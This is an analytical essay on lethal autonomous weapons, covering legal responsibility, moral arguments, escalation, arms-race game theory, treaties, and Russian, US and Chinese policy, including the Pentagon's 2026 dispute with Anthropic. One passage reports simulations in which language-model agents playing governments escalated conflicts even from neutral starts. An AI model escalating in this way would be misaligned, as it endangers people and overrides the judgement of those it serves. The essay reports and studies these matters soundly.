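
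It is simpler to judge the commander for her own act of deploying the weapon. Crootof notes that war crimes require a wilful act, and that international tribunals have usually counted recklessness, or knowingly accepting a risk, as wilful. An officer who sent a weapon that could not distinguish between targets into a city would be directly liable. Our commander would probably be liable too if she knew that the link failed most nights and that villagers used the road.

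But Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the earlier example of a munition over a road junction, the chance that a civilian lorry would turn up was 86% in four hours and 8% in ten minutes. A commander who knew these figures and launched the munition to fly for four hours would be reckless, and a prosecutor could at least argue that she knew what would happen. If she had launched it for ten minutes, the prosecutor would struggle to argue this, even if her decision was careless.

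Bo and colleagues identify two further gaps. States have not agreed on an international definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and they have not made it a crime to neglect precautions. International courts therefore do not punish carelessness that falls short of recklessness. Crootof opposes extending war crimes to cover negligence because she fears it would weaken a system of criminal law that took nearly seventy years to build. Evidence is also a problem, though Bo and colleagues think digital logs might help investigators. A log from the turret could show when the link failed and what target profile the commander had set, but it might not show why the network labelled a farmer as a threat.

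### State responsibility and "war torts"

A legal analysis in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) examines which state is accountable when software selects a target and civilians die. The usual starting point is that a state is responsible for every breach of international law by its armed forces. Pacholska applies this rule to the villagers with machetes. If an autonomous gun fires on them without anyone checking who they are, the commander has failed to take feasible precautions, and the state is responsible for that failure even if nobody proves she intended harm.

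In Pacholska's other version of the story, the gun alerts the commander, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander gives the order to fire. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that if the commander did everything feasible, this honest and reasonable mistake breaks no law. The state would then owe nothing, even though civilians were attacked. Pacholska cites a 2005 ruling by the commission that settled claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which looked for deliberate or indiscriminate attacks and did not treat damage to civilian property as enough to show a breach. Other scholars think that attacking civilians is a breach even if the attacker was mistaken.

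She stresses that this gap has nothing to do with AI, but autonomous weapons could make it matter more often. A commander who closed the road, evacuated the village and limited the turret to one hour might also claim a reasonable mistake if people still appeared, and the state could call the network's error a technical failure. Pacholska notes that the law usually excuses a simple mechanical malfunction, but a design fault that reviewers overlooked may make the state responsible. A misclassification by a network that works exactly as built does not fit neatly into either category.

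Crootof would shift the focus from guilt to compensation. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages without proving a crime. She uses "war tort" to mean a serious violation of IHL for which a state must pay. For autonomous weapons she proposes strict liability, so the state would pay however careful it had been, as the owner of a dangerous animal does in many countries. Victims would not have to prove which programmer or officer was careless. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use the weapons less often, since taking reasonable care would not free them from paying, as it would under a negligence rule.

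USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. This suggests that states may prefer paying compensation to accepting blame. Crootof writes that the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, which contradicts the account by Kahn and colleagues. Under strict liability, the families could have been compensated without anyone first establishing which account was right.

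No such system exists, and victims would struggle to find a court. When Crootof wrote, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. She suggests a special tribunal with independent representatives who could sue on victims' behalf, but the states that use these weapons would have to agree to it.

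Her definition also leaves a gap. If a reasonable mistake does not violate IHL, as Pacholska suggests, it isn't a war tort either, so strict liability doesn't apply. A treaty could close this gap by making a state pay whenever its autonomous weapon kills a civilian, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The villagers' relatives would then receive money, but no one would owe them the explanation Sparrow thinks they deserve.

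## The moral and military arguments for and against

Some opponents would still want autonomous weapons banned even if a treaty made states pay compensation for every civilian the weapons killed. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do and, separately, whether they should choose people to kill even if they can. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, argued that they should not, however accurate they become.

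### Dignity

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person is acceptable only if a human has considered whether that death is necessary in the circumstances.
2. An autonomous weapon kills whoever matches its target profile. No human considers the particular person, and the machine cannot, because it has no grasp of what a life is worth.
3. The weapon therefore wrongs the people it kills, including enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill.

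Heyns defends the first premise by comparing the use of autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences. A legislature that imposes such sentences decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and human rights bodies reject this because no judge can weigh the individual case. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon also decides in advance about people he has never seen. Asaro (2012) similarly argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that judges and soldiers may use a machine's help but cannot hand over their duty to consider the case.

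Human deliberation sometimes leads to mercy. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a damaged Allied bomber. He could have shot it down and qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns cites him as someone who held back from a lawful killing, which a weapon built to use all the force the law permits would never do.

One reply to the dignity argument is that artillery shells and mines understand nothing either. The philosopher and Swiss diplomat Ariadna Pop, giving her own views on a Red Cross blog, argues in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that if dignity rests on our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us violates it, and if it rests on humans' high rank among beings, so does a fatal virus. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person decides to fire each shell, but a gunner who shells a wood doesn't consider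 the people in it one by one, and a commander who sends an autonomous drone over the same wood makes much the same kind of decision.

Heyns partly accepts this. He does not require a human decision about every shot, and he thinks humans could keep meaningful control over a weapon that entered a building to kill one commander they had identified. So he does not object to all killing by machines. Opponents of autonomous weapons can consistently hold that mines wrong their victims too, and Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, counts this among the reasons for banning mines.

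Another reply is that victims may care more about being spared than about who decides. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten bystanders and machines would kill five. Heyns would still object to using the machines, because he thinks the right to life protects a dignified life and not survival alone. His objection is hard to accept when following it would mean five more deaths. The dignity argument seems strongest for enemy soldiers, who lose a chance of mercy, and weakest for bystanders. Sparrow, who raised the problem of responsibility, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, though he still finds something disrespectful in such targeting.

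Campaigners often cite polls in which most people oppose autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment on the reasons for this opposition. In it, 999 American adults read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Only 7% of those told nothing about error rates chose the autonomous drone. Others were told that the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians by mistake. Their odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times those of participants told that the risks were equal.

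Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition to autonomous weapons. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they found that information about errors had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. These results make polls poor evidence for the dignity argument, though it could be right even if few people share it.

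### Arkin's argument about soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons, which starts from the fact that soldiers sometimes behave badly. In 2006 the US military surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those who were less angry.

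Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if machines can obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them will save civilians, and armies may have a moral duty to use them. He thinks machines can meet this standard in narrow missions, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation.

He gives several reasons for optimism. A machine need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also report crimes by the soldiers beside it. According to *Warfare* (2026), up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

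None of this is evidence about present weapons. Lacking emotion does not make a weapon lawful if its detector misses nearly everyone at night. Arkin (2015) supported a moratorium until research settled whether the humanitarian benefit was real, and said he was not averse to a ban if that benefit proved unattainable. People who cite him in favour of fielding such weapons now omit his condition.

Asaro gives the best answer to Arkin. He argues that software able to tell civilians from fighters should advise soldiers instead of replacing their judgement. A soldier firing a remote-controlled gun from ten kilometres away is in no physical danger, so he too can wait before firing. He may still be angry, but the software could warn him or block the shot. Most of the advantages Arkin describes are therefore available without removing the human, as long as the radio link works.

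Arkin's argument also applies better to crimes of panic and rage than to crimes that commanders order. *Crimes of Dispassion* warns that killing by autonomous weapons would turn violence into an authorised routine and erode moral restraint. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that soldiers can refuse unethical orders. An army of machines would carry out a massacre as readily as a lawful attack unless its designers had prevented this, and they might well work for the government that ordered the massacre.

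### How to test Arkin's claim

Heyns suggested a comparison modelled on the Turing test, in which experts look at the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. The Iraq survey could not provide the human results for this comparison, because its 10% figure is the share of people who admitted to certain acts, including damage to property, rather than an error rate per decision to shoot.

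A fair test would put soldiers and machines through the same staged situations, including surrenders, wounded fighters, decoys and armed farmers. It would count missed lawful targets as well as wrongful shots, since a machine that never fired would make no wrongful shots. Arkin's own standard requires that military performance not suffer. The test would also need a group of soldiers using remote-controlled guns, with the same software advising them. If the autonomous machine did better than ordinary soldiers but no better than this group, the results would not justify removing the human.

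If soldiers fired wrongly in 2% of encounters and machines in 1%, such a trial would need about 2,300 independent encounters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No army has published anything like it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores language models' simulated targeting choices against the laws of war and a measure of acceptable civilian harm drawn from American military practice. This is a useful start, but it doesn't test whether a machine can recognise a surrender through smoke.

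### Speed, numbers and broken links

Armies want autonomous weapons mainly for military reasons, most commonly to keep their own soldiers out of danger. That is a good reason to use uncrewed weapons but not necessarily autonomous ones, because remote control also protects soldiers. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control when attacks come too fast for people to respond, when there are too few operators, or when the communications link fails.

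The argument from speed is very strong for guns like Phalanx, which have only seconds to stop a missile, but much weaker for weapons that target people. A man takes more than three minutes to walk across 300 metres of open ground, long enough for a guard to look at him, although an armed man can shoot before he has crossed. A rule could allow autonomous weapons that stop missiles and forbid those that target people.

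Jamming is a better argument for autonomy in attack. But terminal guidance is enough when a human has already chosen the target, so an army needs weapons that search an area on their own only to hit targets nobody has seen yet. Such weapons can be valuable against vehicles behind enemy lines, but this is also the use in which commanders know least about who is nearby.

### Machines that answer each other's fire

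Asaro warns that autonomous weapons could start or widen a conflict when no political leader wanted it. Suppose two armies have a total of 100 automatic turrets along a disputed border, each set to return fire. If each turret mistook something harmless, such as a hunter's shot, for an attack once in 10,000 hours, there would be a false alarm about every four days. The turret would fire across the border, and the turrets on the other side would fire back. Before an officer could intervene, both armies might have casualties and a recording of the other side shooting.

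Asaro compares this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones index. Share prices recovered most of the loss the same day. A military accident is harder to undo, partly because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the other side may think an error was deliberate.

The best reply is that machines can also slow a crisis down. A frightened sentry may shoot first, while a turret can take a hit and hold fire until ordered to shoot, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. Governments may also care less about losing machines than people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026)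 judges that AI in proxy wars is somewhat likely to raise the risk of war between great powers, but leaves open whether it might help manage crises just as much. The danger depends heavily on how a weapon is set up, above all on whether it may return fire without permission.

A related worry is that language models advising commanders could escalate conflicts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions. The results are weak evidence about current models because the models tested are now old, and even weaker evidence about turrets because the models were playing governments.

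### Cheaper wars and wider spread

Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. Heyns argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons would weaken this restraint, so wars might become more frequent even if each killed fewer people. For example, total deaths would rise if each war killed 20% fewer people but wars became more than 25% more frequent.

Critics object that by the same reasoning smart bombs and high-altitude bombing would also be wrong, since they protect the side that uses them. Heyns replies that reducing a soldier's risk differs from a war in which one side risks nobody at all. But remote-controlled drones already make such one-sided attacks possible, so autonomy adds less to this problem than he suggests. In Ukraine, both armies have lost many soldiers despite using drones. The argument applies best to strikes on much weaker enemies, especially when a government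 would have done nothing if it had to send troops.

The weapons may also spread beyond armies. A criminal gang with five pilots can fly about five remote-controlled drones at once, but with autonomous ones it could launch hundreds. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in Jeremy Kahn's *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (2021), called small drones of this kind "a poor man's weapon of mass destruction". A treaty between states would not stop a gang from fitting a cheap civilian computer to a drone, but it could keep armies from ordering such drones by the million, and so reduce the number that thieves and smugglers could get.

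Police use raises a different problem, which is misuse by governments. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that the mere threat of autonomous weapons could frighten people away from peaceful protests. A dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse or change sides. With machines, he would need the loyalty of far fewer people. Supporters of military use can answer that a state could ban autonomous weapons in policing and keep them for war, but a dictator would have little reason to obey his own ban.

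### The arms race as a game

Many officials acknowledge some of these dangers but oppose a ban because they expect rivals to cheat. Robert Trager, a political scientist quoted by Jeremy Kahn, said countries that fear an adversary's autonomous weapons are unlikely to give up their own unilaterally. Pakistan has campaigned for a ban but insists that it needs such weapons against India until a ban covers every country.

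In a simple game that illustrates the logic, States A and B each choose to build autonomous weapons or refrain. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

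Verification can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other state to build too, so that both get 1. A state that cheats while the other refrains then expects *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*. Refraining, which gives it 3, is better if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, they would have to catch more than about 78%.

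Even good verification does not guarantee restraint. If A expects B to cheat, A gets only *q* by refraining and 1 by building, so it still builds. The two states also need some reason to trust each other. *q* may also be low, because an inspector can hardly tell from a turret's exterior whether it has an autonomous mode. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly notes that nobody has a method to verify that an advanced AI model will not escalate a conflict catastrophically.

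Mutual interest can restrain states even without inspectors. Suppose every state that builds the weapons loses 2 points through accidents, thefts and attacks by armed groups. Building alone then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 each state gets if both refrain. If the other state builds, building yields −1 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from refraining. Each state therefore does better by refraining, whatever the other does. Any loss greater than 1 has the same effect.

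Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell hope that great powers will take this view of small drones that hunt people, since such drones would give terrorists a power that only states have now. Noel Sharkey of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called their position a fringe view, because the campaign worries just as much about large autonomous aircraft. The game suggests that the smaller weapons would be easier to ban, because a great power gains less from them and has more to fear from their spread.

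The real contest has more than two players, including companies as well as states. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher whom Hiebert quotes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, warned of a "race to the bottom" if governments reward the first company willing to cross an ethical line. States also face each other repeatedly, which makes restraint easier because each can punish the other's cheating later.

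### Blinding lasers and land mines

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, outlawed a weapon that American and Chinese arms makers had already developed. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol, though it provides for no inspections. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons point out that the great powers gave up a new weapon early and that such lasers have not become a normal weapon of war.

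Sceptics answer that these states gave up little by banning blinding lasers, because armies kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs and had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. In the game, a state that built blinding lasers while others refrained would have gained little more than by refraining too. An autonomous drone that can find tanks despite jamming offers a much larger military advantage.

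Anti-personnel mines were useful and common when Canada hosted the negotiations that led to the 1997 ban. More than 160 states joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced outsiders. Many arms makers stopped production, and in 2014 the United States promised not to use these mines outside the Korean Peninsula. President Trump dropped that promise in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

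The withdrawals of 2025 are the best evidence for the sceptics. The five countries that gave notice, from Finland to Poland, all border Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. They did not want to do without a weapon their likely enemy would use, much as the payoff table predicts. But Norway also borders Russia and stayed, and most other members have little reason to leave because they face no such threat. The treaty also stopped the five countries from using mines for years before they withdrew, in Poland's case for more than a decade.

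Trager adds that governments knew what mines could do when they gave them up, whereas autonomous weapons are still new. This makes states reluctant to promise anything now, although the laser ban shows that they sometimes will. Waiting also makes a ban harder, because armies are less willing to give up a weapon once they have built their plans around it. Drones that hunt people without supervision are still rare enough that most armies would lose little from a ban, as with the lasers. Autonomous weapons that attack vehicles and radars are already more established, closer to mines in 1997, and the states that feel most threatened would probably be the first to leave a treaty that banned them.

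## National policies of Russia, the United States and China

Russia, the United States and China all accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and none has renounced all such weapons. The United States has published detailed rules for approving them. Russia and China have published mainly diplomatic papers, which are weaker evidence of what their armies are allowed to do.

### Russia's case against new limits

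In 2024, Russia gave the GGE a working paper on its "approaches" to lethal autonomous weapons, which is archived in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In a detailed submission to the UN Secretary-General that year, Russia argued that existing law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, so states only need to apply it faithfully. It saw no convincing reason for bans or restrictions, and thought it premature even to negotiate "rules of behaviour". In another paper that year, it added that the law does not need to be adapted to these weapons (Russian Federation, 2024).

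Russia's position was the same in September 2026, when its delegate addressed the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he welcomed the GGE's final report but again saw no convincing argument for additional limits. Three months earlier, in a paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) had argued that states should agree on basic terms, including "AI", before discussing restrictions. This argument is now weaker for autonomous weapons, because the GGE has since agreed on a characterization of them that doesn't depend on AI.

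Russia also claims that autonomous weapons are more humane. In its 2024 submission, it treats as common knowledge that they can make fewer errors than human operators, whose mistakes it attributes to their "mental or physical state, moral, religious, and ethical attitudes". Arkin makes a similar argument about fear and anger. Russia goes further by listing moral attitudes among the causes of error, although a moral attitude led Franz Stigler to spare the damaged bomber. The submission gives no error rates for machines or soldiers.

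### Human control as Russia defines it

Russia would define a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions without any operator involvement. "Ordnance" normally includes munitions, so the definition might exclude a loitering munition like the V2U even if it picked its own targets. Because the definition doesn't mention targets or force, it might also cover a driverless ammunition carrier.

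Russia's 2024 submission calls human control an important constraint, but leaves its form to each state and accepts means other than direct control. Some of the means it lists would limit an attack, such as restrictions on target types, area and duration. Others are ordinary quality control, including reliable parts, supervised production and proper disposal. Russia does not specify which of these an army must use, so an army could claim human control on the basis of factory inspections alone.

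A stricter sentence in the submission states that the control system should allow a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene and switch the weapon off. The upper-level system could be another program. The Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators examined had no antennas for contact with an operator, so neither an operator nor an upper-level system could have stopped them in flight. Russia could reply that these drones were ordnance, or that it had controlled them by choosing the area beforehand.

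Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as political and unrelated to law. In its June 2026 paper, it also objects to discussing the "reliability, explainability and traceability" of military AI because it considers them subjective. The same paper lists greater reliability as a way to maintain human control, which is hard to reconcile with that objection.

Russia's position on responsibility is clearer. In its 2024 submission, it assigns responsibility to the official who gives the weapon its mission and orders its use, and requires that official to understand how the weapon works. This would cover the commander who switched on the turret beside the road, but Russia opposes any international procedure for checking what she knew. It also wants each state to control its own weapons reviews, with no duty to publish the results.

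### Russian doctrine and drone forces

Russian military writers have been more cautious about autonomy than these papers might suggest. They commonly held that an operator should stay in the decision cycle. In 2021, Edmonds and colleagues found that Russian strategists valued AI mainly for "information dominance", the ability to use battlefield data while preventing the enemy from doing so. Predictions of total autonomy came partly from how Russians interpreted American plans, which reflects the fear that drives the arms-race game. State-owned companies led most of the development, and Russia was short of skilled specialists.

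The war in Ukraine has since changed the organisation. The defence ministry opened a department for artificial intelligence in 2022 and a drone centre called Rubikon in 2024, which develops tactics and fights at the front. In December 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, and in November 2025 one of its officers said it had been formed. These bodies are evidence that Russia takes drones seriously, but most of its drones have human pilots. Russia has no publicly known rule on who must approve a weapon that selects its own targets, or what tests it must pass.

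### A weapon's path through Directive 3000.09

The United States does have such a rule. Under Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, an official first has to determine whether a proposed weapon needs a special review by senior leaders. The answer depends on who selects the target, what the target is, and whether the weapon is defending or attacking. These examples apply the text of the Department of Defense to weapons like those discussed earlier:

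| Proposed weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A turret that fires only at targets a guard has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no other mode |
| The same turret with an added autonomous mode | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people against objects in an urgent or massed attack |
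| A supervised turret that shoots at people approaching the base | Yes | The exemption for defence covers only objects |
| A loitering munition that hunts for any lorry of a certain type | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not defensive |
| An autonomous jammer used against drones | No | It uses neither lethal nor physical force |

The exemptions do not cover all defensive weapons, and none lets an army skip the review for an autonomous weapon that shoots people. An exempt weapon skips only this extra review and still needs testing and the ordinary approvals. Before formal development and again before fielding, officials must record why they consider it exempt.

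If the army wants the loitering munition, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The army must show them that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" and guards against failures and tampering, and that there is a credible testing plan. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review.

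Under the directive, the design must keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. A munition that cannot stay within those limits must either break off or request further input from the operator. If it has also lost its radio link, it cannot request input and would have to break off. A munition that loses its link but is still within its limits may continue.

The army needs a second approval before it fields the munition, and this time the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. The army must by then have test results as well as plans. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 summary, a weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", which the directive says include enemies who adapt. Operators need training and a screen that clearly shows what the machine will do and what they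 must do. The legal review must also be complete.

The munition needs two new approvals if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. A routine software update might not require new approvals, even though retraining can make a detector worse in some conditions. However, the directive requires the services to monitor for changes that call for more testing.

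The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. A waiver makes sense if soldiers are dying because they lack a weapon. But it also makes the senior review easiest to skip in wartime, when mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, flight time or search area. The officials could refuse to approve four-hour flights over a road that civilians use, but the directive does not require them to.

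Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was then known to have gone through the senior review. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any of them. The lack of known cases could mean that the review deterred proposals, that the armed services treated their weapons as exempt, or that the approvals were secret.

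### The human in the loop

The directive requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise without choosing each target, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. Many people, including some officials, believe that it requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the American news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The statement is wrong if "in the loop" means that a human approves each target, but the official may have meant that a human always orders a weapon's use and answers for it.

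Congress has considered putting part of this policy into law. The Senate's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and required reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. NOTUS reported that the draft did not specify what that judgment would involve. A defence secretary would find a law harder to change than a directive, but would be restrained very little by a law that used the same vague phrase.

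### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The difference between human judgment and a human in the loop mattered in early 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

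Pentagon officials said that the law and the chain of command should govern how the military uses its tools. They said they had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but would not let a supplier dictate operational decisions. They argued that a commander who relied on Claude could not risk its supplier objecting during a battle.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 26 February that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he did not oppose them in principle. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

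The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. In March Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. An appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the directive allows them after review, so "all lawful purposes" includes them and the Pentagon's assurance would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and the clause it published has a similar gap. The clause bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, so the protection depends on a policy that the Pentagon writes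 and can revise.

A supplier's terms are a poor way to govern weapons. A company can change them, a competitor can offer looser ones, and voters have no say in either. The Pentagon was right that public authorities should make these rules, but that did not oblige Anthropic to sell a product for a use it considered unsafe.

Anthropic's restriction on weapons and the senior review both concern weapons that select targets, not software that helps humans choose them. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the war, the United States also struck an Iranian girls' school after reportedly outdated data had labelled it a military facility. Given this scope, neither the restriction nor the review would necessarily have prevented such a strike.

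### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The memorandum does not say whether the senior review should become easier. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, which suggests a faster process, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, it could hardly approve a drone that searched for targets without a radio link.

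In a letter a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what safeguards would apply if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He too wanted Congress to protect the human role by law, though. His trust seems more justified for faults that endanger the military's own troops than for faults that endanger civilians, which a military may tolerate more easily.

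The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to the public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without making it public.

The memorandum is also relevant to the dispute with Anthropic, although it names no company. Agencies must make sure that no supplier can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) interprets these requirements as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

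### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive was under revision, the Pentagon reorganised how it buys and uses uncrewed machines. In July 2026 Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Hegseth had put one manager in charge of all uncrewed ground vehicles, all small uncrewed aircraft and almost all uncrewed sea vehicles. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the American military's twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would set up its own component.

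Hegseth drew his main argument for the Autonomous Warfare Command from the war in Ukraine. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he said no single type of drone wins wars and an army needs a system built to adapt. The command would therefore combine procurement with combat, so that soldiers could tell engineers what had failed and quickly get a better version. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command.

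The Autonomous Warfare Command did not yet exist in early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee for commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

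The command's mission is to build and use large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines, many of which may have human operators despite the command's name. Its creation does not change who may approve an autonomous weapon, but it could add pressure to speed up the review, because two rounds of senior approval are slow for a force that wants new software in weeks. The revised directive's treatment of software updates may therefore matter more than its definition of autonomy.

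### China's narrow definition

China takes a different approach, opposing a category of weapon that hardly any army would want. In a 2018 position paper to the GGE, it listed five characteristics of a LAWS:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
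- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

On the usual reading of China's definition, a weapon must have all five characteristics. The turret on the fence doesn't qualify as a LAWS, even with its switch in the third position, because somebody can turn it off. Harpy doesn't qualify either, since it attacks only radars. Kokhanovskyy's "Terminator mode" drones come much closer. They had no link and, by his account, attacked whatever they saw, but nothing suggests that they taught themselves new abilities, so a ban based on China's definition would not cover them either.

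In April 2018 a Chinese delegate supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China defined these weapons so narrowly that this was a small concession. It may sincerely fear machines that nobody can stop, and its definition describes the most dangerous kind. But the definition would also leave Chinese arms makers free to build nearly everything else. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", so its army evidently expected to need such technology.

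China developed the idea in a 2022 working paper that separates unacceptable from acceptable autonomous weapons. It wants to ban the unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics. Acceptable ones may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow humans to suspend them at any time. Russia, by contrast, warned in its 2024 submission against dividing these weapons into "good" and "bad".

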